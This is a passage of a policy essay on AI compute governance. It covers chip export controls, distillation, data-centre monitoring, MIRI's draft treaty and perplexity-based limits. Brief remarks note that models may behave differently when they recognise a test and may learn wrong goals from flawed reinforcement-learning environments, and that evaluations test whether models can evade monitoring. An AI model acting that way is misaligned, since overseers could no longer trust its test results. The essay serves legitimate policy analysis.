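A public saving can also favour one side. Scale-dependent gains, such as the transformer's, favour whoever has more chips. A method that helped small runs most would favour developers with fewer chips. If it cut compute a hundredfold for a run of 10^25 FLOP but only tenfold for one of 10^26, the two developers in the example would end up level. Sample efficiency might work like this if a learner soon extracted nearly everything useful from the available text, because extra chips would then add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. It weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so the followers gradually catch up.

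Nobody has shown that language models are near such a ceiling, and a more sample-efficient learner might raise it by getting more out of the same text. If anything, the methods demonstrated so far would make chip controls more effective. The ensembles in the Slowrun contest saved text by using about a hundred times more compute, which favors a country with many chips.

### DeepSeek and its rivals

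The Chinese company DeepSeek became the main example in this argument in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, including 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, the model it was built on. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this with a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, and warns that many claims about how little R1 cost are exaggerated. The table gives Epoch AI's training compute figures and Epoch Capabilities Index scores for later models. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

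| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

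Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the updated R1 matched it with an eighth of the compute. Five months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came within two points of it with less than a tenth of the compute. Both cases plainly show the access effect happening quickly.

These figures cover only final training runs, so they don't show that chip limits have failed. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Both Chinese companies spent much more of their compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying published methods had not spared them the cost of research. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute at the frontier. It also quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying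 that the gap between Chinese and American AI may actually be widening.

### The lag in months

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The formula gives the same seven-month lag for a tenfold gap in compute if both sides improve their methods tenfold and increase their FLOP fivefold each year. The match may be a coincidence, since the rates are uncertain, but the calculation shows that a short lag is compatible with a large and lasting gap in compute.

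More recent estimates of the gap depend on the test. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

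How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one public leaderboard and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest American models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3's successor took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model, but was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. For the abilities that matter most to governments, such as hacking, the longer estimates of the lag are probably more reliable, because developers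 have less opportunity to tune their models to government tests.

### Distillation as a way round the controls

Distillation breaks the assumption that developers can use only the models they train. A company short of chips can distil an American model and so benefit from the compute used to train it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that growing use of the technique in China could undercut export controls.

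Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, takes relatively little text. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, which would close much, but not all, of a tenfold compute gap.

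Distillation saves less when the student is much smaller than the teacher. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, and it helps a follower catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader. American companies can also restrict access to their best models.

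Safeguards against distillation have begun to make it harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that they have helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), which the company had planned to release in November. If the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will depend more on their own chips, and chip controls will matter more.

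### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had also been getting compute by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is intended to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

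The rule defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the 16 bits usual in training, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in a little over four months. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold in a year, they could then train a model as good as V3 in about two weeks. The rule's fixed limit therefore becomes outdated in the same way as the thresholds for models, even though the broader policy depends on relative amounts of compute.

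Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on, but it exempts companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on exporting AI model weights. The Trump administration had already stopped enforcing that rule. The repeal matters more as training needs less compute, because stolen or exported weights give a rival a finished model without any training, which chip controls don't prevent.

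People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months and expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to computing abroad. Z.AI's GLM-5.5, designed with about 3 trillion parameters, could slip into 2027. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and the companies have an interest in how Washington sees the rule. Still, the delays are consistent with a simple calculation. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and its methods improved tenfold a year, it would need 12 months to reach today's frontier without any growth in compute, instead of seven with growth.

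Z.AI has also responded by making its models more efficient. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Buying Chinese chips is a less attractive alternative for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, it also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable.

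The rule could still change. BIS issued it as an interim rule and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress will scrutinise the administration's approach closely.

### Chips for running models

Better training methods do not reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, unless they also make the model smaller. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so at two FLOP per parameter it uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. At that rate, processing 46 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 did. A service with 10 million users, each using 100,000 tokens a day, would process that many in 46 days. Coding agents, which read and write text for hours, can use far more than 100,000 tokens a day per person.

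Even if an AI system learned as sample-efficiently as a person, a country's chip supply would still limit how many copies it could run. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the top speed of one H100. Even if training such a system needed almost no compute, China's two million H100-equivalents could run at most about two million copies at once. The United States could run about seven times as many, based on Epoch's figures for each country's share of world compute.

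Chip controls would therefore still limit how much a rival could do with a very efficient learner, such as how many AI researchers it could run or how many networks it could attack at once. Pilz and colleagues add that a country with more chips could use them for defence, for example by running many copies of a model to detect attacks, even if its rivals' models were nearly as good. They warn that this defence may not work in biology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed. One copy might be enough to design the agent, in which case limiting the total number of chips would offer little protection.

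## Monitoring data centres when training runs shrink

Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy. Monitoring is meant to show where the chips are and what their owners do with them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report their own training compute and have no independent way to check the figures. Researchers have proposed several ways to check, but most work best when training runs are large.

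### Registers, chip tracking and inspections

The simplest scheme is a register of large clusters, which are groups of linked chips that can work on one task. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, told cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, a cluster that size could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, in three days. A cluster one-thirtieth the size could do the same in three months without having to be reported.

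Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips, because few companies make them and hidden data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Or each chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software for this looks feasible and fairly cheap. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could fake its answers.

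The US Congress is considering a version of this idea, the Chip Security Act, as part of its annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for by moving chips. Location checks also do not show what a chip is computing.

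Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" to detect secret training runs. A data centre would record every job its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample to check the records. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a secret training run. Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient but still let the chips answer users' questions.

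*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It considers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Many of the devices don't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof counters of each chip's FLOP, are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

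### The agreement proposed by MIRI

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and want to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which sets these limits:

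| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

Before a run that needed approval, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an agreed list. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. If the two leading countries agreed that a site was suspicious, its government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

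The ban starts at a hundredth of the American threshold, slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to allow for better algorithms, and they call the numbers best guesses. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to slow down anyone who breaks the rules. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The limit is a compromise. Few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI concedes that a cluster that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

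### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips in a training run depends on its total compute, the speed of each chip and the length of the run:

chips = training compute ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, and a run lasts 90 days, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The power figures below are scaled down from Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

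| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 42 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 420 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | 32 | 42 kilowatts |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2 | 2.6 kilowatts |

The last row shows the compute needed to train a model with 5 trillion parameters on a single pass through 200 million tokens, about as much as a person takes in by adulthood. This training run would need two chips, which together draw about as much power as an electric kettle.

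Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 1,000 perform about 3 × 10^24, so detection becomes uncertain somewhere between those two figures. A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be hard to hide, one at the European threshold of 10^25 is a borderline case, and one of 10^23 could fit in an ordinary office building.

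Developers can also use fewer chips by training for longer or buying faster ones. A year-long run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 800 H100s. At the speed that the developers of Thomson-1.0-Large got from Nvidia's newer B200s, a 90-day run would need about 900 of them. Developers could also spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention.

A small run could also go undetected in a large data centre that inspectors already know about. Suppose inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the compute in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. A secret run on 3,200 of them would use about 3 per cent of the total and show up as a gap in the records. A run on 32 chips would use 0.03 per cent, well within the 1 per cent that inspectors could not account for. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from noise.

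### How cheaper training weakens an agreement

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that an agreement like MIRI's weakens in two ways when training needs less compute. If developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, governments have to lower the threshold. If the training also fits on a cluster too small to require registration, lowering the threshold isn't enough, because nobody is monitoring the cluster. Governments would then have to register smaller clusters too, which would be harder and would intrude on more people. Barnett thinks this approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

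MIRI's agreement leaves up to 16 H100s unregistered, enough to perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows how long different training runs would take to shrink to that size, using the lowest and highest estimates Barnett cites for the yearly fall in compute requirements and the 10-fold rate between them.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | 3-fold fall a year | 10-fold fall a year | 60-fold fall a year |
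|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| 10^25 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^26 | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

A secret project might lack the good data and stronger models that made compute requirements fall at the faster rates. An agreement that stopped training runs from growing might also slow the fall, because some of the largest reductions grow with the size of the run. But a new learning method could cut compute requirements suddenly.

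Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, recovering control of chips that have spread too widely as "difficult", and distrust of monitoring equipment as "reversible". The distinction makes sense because governments can look for smuggled chips or redesign a faulty sensor, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. Barnett adds that nobody knows how much progress would be too much, so governments might only find out after it had happened.

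A learner as sample-efficient as a person might need anywhere from about 10^20 to more than 10^25 FLOP. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks even superhuman AI might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which the commenter estimates would take 27 hours on one H100. The commenter argues that governments could not realistically enforce a limit that low and should choose a plan that does not depend on one.

### Restricting research on efficiency

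Barnett's plan therefore restricts research as well as training. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI development back for more than a few months. These restrictions follow MIRI's draft agreement, which covers research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute needed to train them, and the design of faster AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

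Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on training compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. They cite the fact that people learn from far less data than models do as evidence that much better algorithms exist. This is a good reason to expect gains in sample efficiency, but only methods that also save compute would make training harder to detect. A ban written only to protect monitoring could therefore allow work like the Slowrun ensembles, which need more chips than ordinary training. MIRI's draft might still cover such work, since the draft also restricts methods that make models more capable.

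A ban would have serious drawbacks. More efficient training makes AI cheaper, saves electricity and lets universities take part, and in an earlier paper Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. Researchers might also face prosecution for publishing ideas that have many harmless uses. Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons as a precedent, but the courts have never settled whether the government can constitutionally apply those rules to private citizens' own work. In 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule, the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996, but those rules held back a technology that now protects online payments.

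The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a cap on compute could make the problem worse by itself. Barnett suggests that researchers short of chips would turn to methods that need less compute to develop and use. Those methods would let training escape monitoring.

### Whether anyone could verify a research ban

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in former AI companies. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. If many of those people disappeared into a secret programme, rival governments would probably notice. There is also a precedent for offering such people other work, since from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons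 scientists to do peaceful research.

Efficiency research does not need a few hundred leading experts, however. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the technical basics of the field. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study, and MIRI's agreement would let anyone own 16 without registration. Inspectors might spot an illegal method in a monitored run, but not in a run below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

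Governments may also refuse to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors, and researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. Barnett warns that watching human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A research ban could probably stop most open publication and the large research programmes at AI companies, which would slow progress considerably. But a government still could not be very confident that a rival had no small secret team. How much that matters depends on whether a small team could find a method that cuts compute requirements a hundredfold, and nobody knows how likely that is.

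### What monitoring could still do

Most AI compute is easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Barnett says that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Monitoring those sites would cover the companies most likely to reach a new capability first, as long as the largest training runs still produce the most capable models.

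But for an agreement against secret training, the number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of that, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s could complete about 60 runs of 10^25 FLOP each in 90 days. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

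Serving millions of users would still take many chips even if training needed far less compute, and operations that large would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) already estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models.

Monitoring large data centres would not stop someone from running a few copies of a dangerous model. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and MIRI's limit for an unregistered cluster allows 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, so an unregistered cluster could hold such a model. Baker and colleagues doubt that a model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous. A government also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the files are easy to copy. For these reasons, Barnett thinks it would be far easier to prevent such models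 from being trained than to control their use.

The remaining argument is that monitoring would give governments time to test models, strengthen defences or negotiate, even if it eventually fails. If compute requirements fall 10-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be out of reach of a 16-chip cluster for about three years. However, Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-proof counters in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Governments could lose most of the benefit if they waited for such counters. They could start using inspectors, cameras and registers much sooner.

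Barnett therefore recommends that governments start now with relatively cheap measures that do not require halting AI development. They could keep records of existing chips, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and require new chips to report their location. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep most of the hardware in large data centres that inspectors can find.

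## Yardsticks other than training compute

Inspectors can find only large training runs, and a legal threshold covers only runs that use enough FLOP. Instead of a fixed FLOP threshold, a rule could depend on how well a model predicts text, what it can do when tested, how much money its developer has, or a FLOP threshold that lawmakers keep revising. To compare these options, suppose that developers learned to train an equally good model on a hundredth of the text.

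### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads one word at a time and assigns a probability to the next word. Suppose it gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

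OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should compare their predictors. OpenAI also published figures for its own models, measured on code they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. At each token, GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing among 2.7 equally likely options and GPT-4 among 2.5. A model at about 0.76, or 2.1 options, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

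Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The post proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. It doesn't say where the first limit should be. A 30 November essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also calls for successive limits but doesn't specify any.

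Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the first reports a loss of 1.0 and the second reports 0.8. That difference is more than twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is not hard.

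OpenAI's curve may also be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company used only a small amount of unseen text, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code.

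### Perplexity when models need less text

Perplexity measures the result of training, so it responds to better learning methods even when training compute doesn't. Chinchilla reached a loss of about 1.94 with 1.4 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If a new method made each token worth a hundred, a model of the same size could reach that loss, and so the same perplexity, with 14 billion tokens and 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, far below Europe's lower threshold. If the developer instead used the method on all 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would fall to about 1.82 according to the Chinchilla formula, lowering perplexity with no change in compute.

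Perplexity also accounts better for some kinds of distillation. The European count excludes the compute used to train teachers such as Kim and colleagues' eight models, but the student's perplexity would reflect what it gained from them.

Some experiments support treating loss as the better guide to ability. Du et al. (2024) found that transformers with the same pre-training loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even when the models and their training datasets differed in size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But the models in each comparison shared the same text corpus, tokenization and architecture. A model that needed a hundredth of the text might well have a different architecture, and nobody knows whether the relationship between loss and ability would still hold.

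Perplexity would probably fail as a yardstick for the most human-like learner. A system that had read 200 million tokens, mostly about biology, might reason like a specialist but still predict random web pages or code badly because its knowledge would be narrow. A perplexity threshold would group it with much weaker models.

Somebody also has to test the model to measure its perplexity, whereas cloud companies can measure chip-hours from outside. Developers can forecast perplexity before training if they have already tried the same recipe at smaller sizes. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before a run of 10^23 FLOP and then achieved a lower one. A new learning method would have no earlier runs to forecast from, and a developer who wanted to stay outside a rule could choose a pessimistic forecast.

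### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's capability scores for the same models, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

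| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, not the most. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, the internal version relies mostly on Anthropic's private tests, so its scores can't be compared with the public ones.

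Another drawback is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity on purpose. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything that crude, but not necessarily subtler versions.

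Larsen and colleagues also ask what would count as cheating if a company started training models to do something other than predict the next token, such as fill in hidden words. GPT-BERT, which did well in the BabyLM contest, learns partly that way. A real advance in sample efficiency could therefore make perplexity hard to interpret even if no one were trying to evade a limit.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

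Existing models provide a partial measure of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its perplexity before post-training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (between 35 and 75 per cent) did not need lower perplexity. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection about code. The result may not hold for closed models, or for companies that respond to a limit by putting all their effort into post-training.

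A limit would also let unused methods pile up. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms, which others could steal or a company that broke the limit could use to catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports the same worry from Anthropic. Methods that improve sample efficiency would be among those that pile up, and they would also let more developers reach the limit with less text. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would provide more time and give companies a standard to improve later.

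### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors placed inside the companies would check the results. These scores and tests measure the finished model, so they would fully reflect a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency.

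They can also address a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack. Some have access to the model and others don't, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such trials are slow and expensive because they need many people. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 10 to 20 per cent. A regulator could not do that for every model, so it would still need a cheap filter such as compute.

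Simpler tests stop being useful once models do well on them. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on the MMLU exam, GPT-4 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls, which would make reassuring results less reliable for the models that most need testing.

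Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many such commitments are promises to act if a model passes a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy argues in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations are "not on track" to support such promises. What outsiders can publish also depends on what the company allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely.

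With high sample efficiency, a model could also learn a dangerous skill after passing its tests. Fifty textbooks of 100,000 words each come to about 6.7 million tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them once would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly three hours on one H100. Current models learn too little from so few tokens for this to matter much. A model as sample-efficient as a person might become competent in a new field this way, and no test of the original model would show it. Testers could teach the model some dangerous material before testing it, but they would have to guess what its users might teach it.

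### Rules based on the developer

A law can also apply to companies above a certain revenue or research budget, regardless of what they train. California's strictest duties already depend partly on revenue. A regulator can find both figures before any training starts, and neither falls when training gets cheaper, so the law would still cover the same large companies.

New companies are the most likely to fall outside tests based on revenue or research spending. A revenue test would not cover Flapping Airplanes, which has no product on sale. A research spending test might cover it once it began to use the money it has raised. Neither would cover a very small team. At the prices Q Labs paid, a team could rent eight H100s for a year for about $130,000, which would provide enough compute to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. A spending threshold low enough to include that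 team would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies. Larger developers could avoid the tests by moving a project into a separate company, booking research under another heading or giving a model away without earning revenue.

Some proposals focus on how developers conduct AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies report how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how they divide their compute, including the compute used for experiments, which a FLOP count for one model leaves out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. If AI systems found a much more sample-efficient method, measures like these might give a regulator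 some warning before a new model used that method. They work only for developers that regulators already watch.

### Compute thresholds that change

Lawmakers could keep measuring training compute but lower the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the case for this on 4 December by disclosing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), he said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP combined with a test of the developer's size, so that the lower figure would apply only to large companies.

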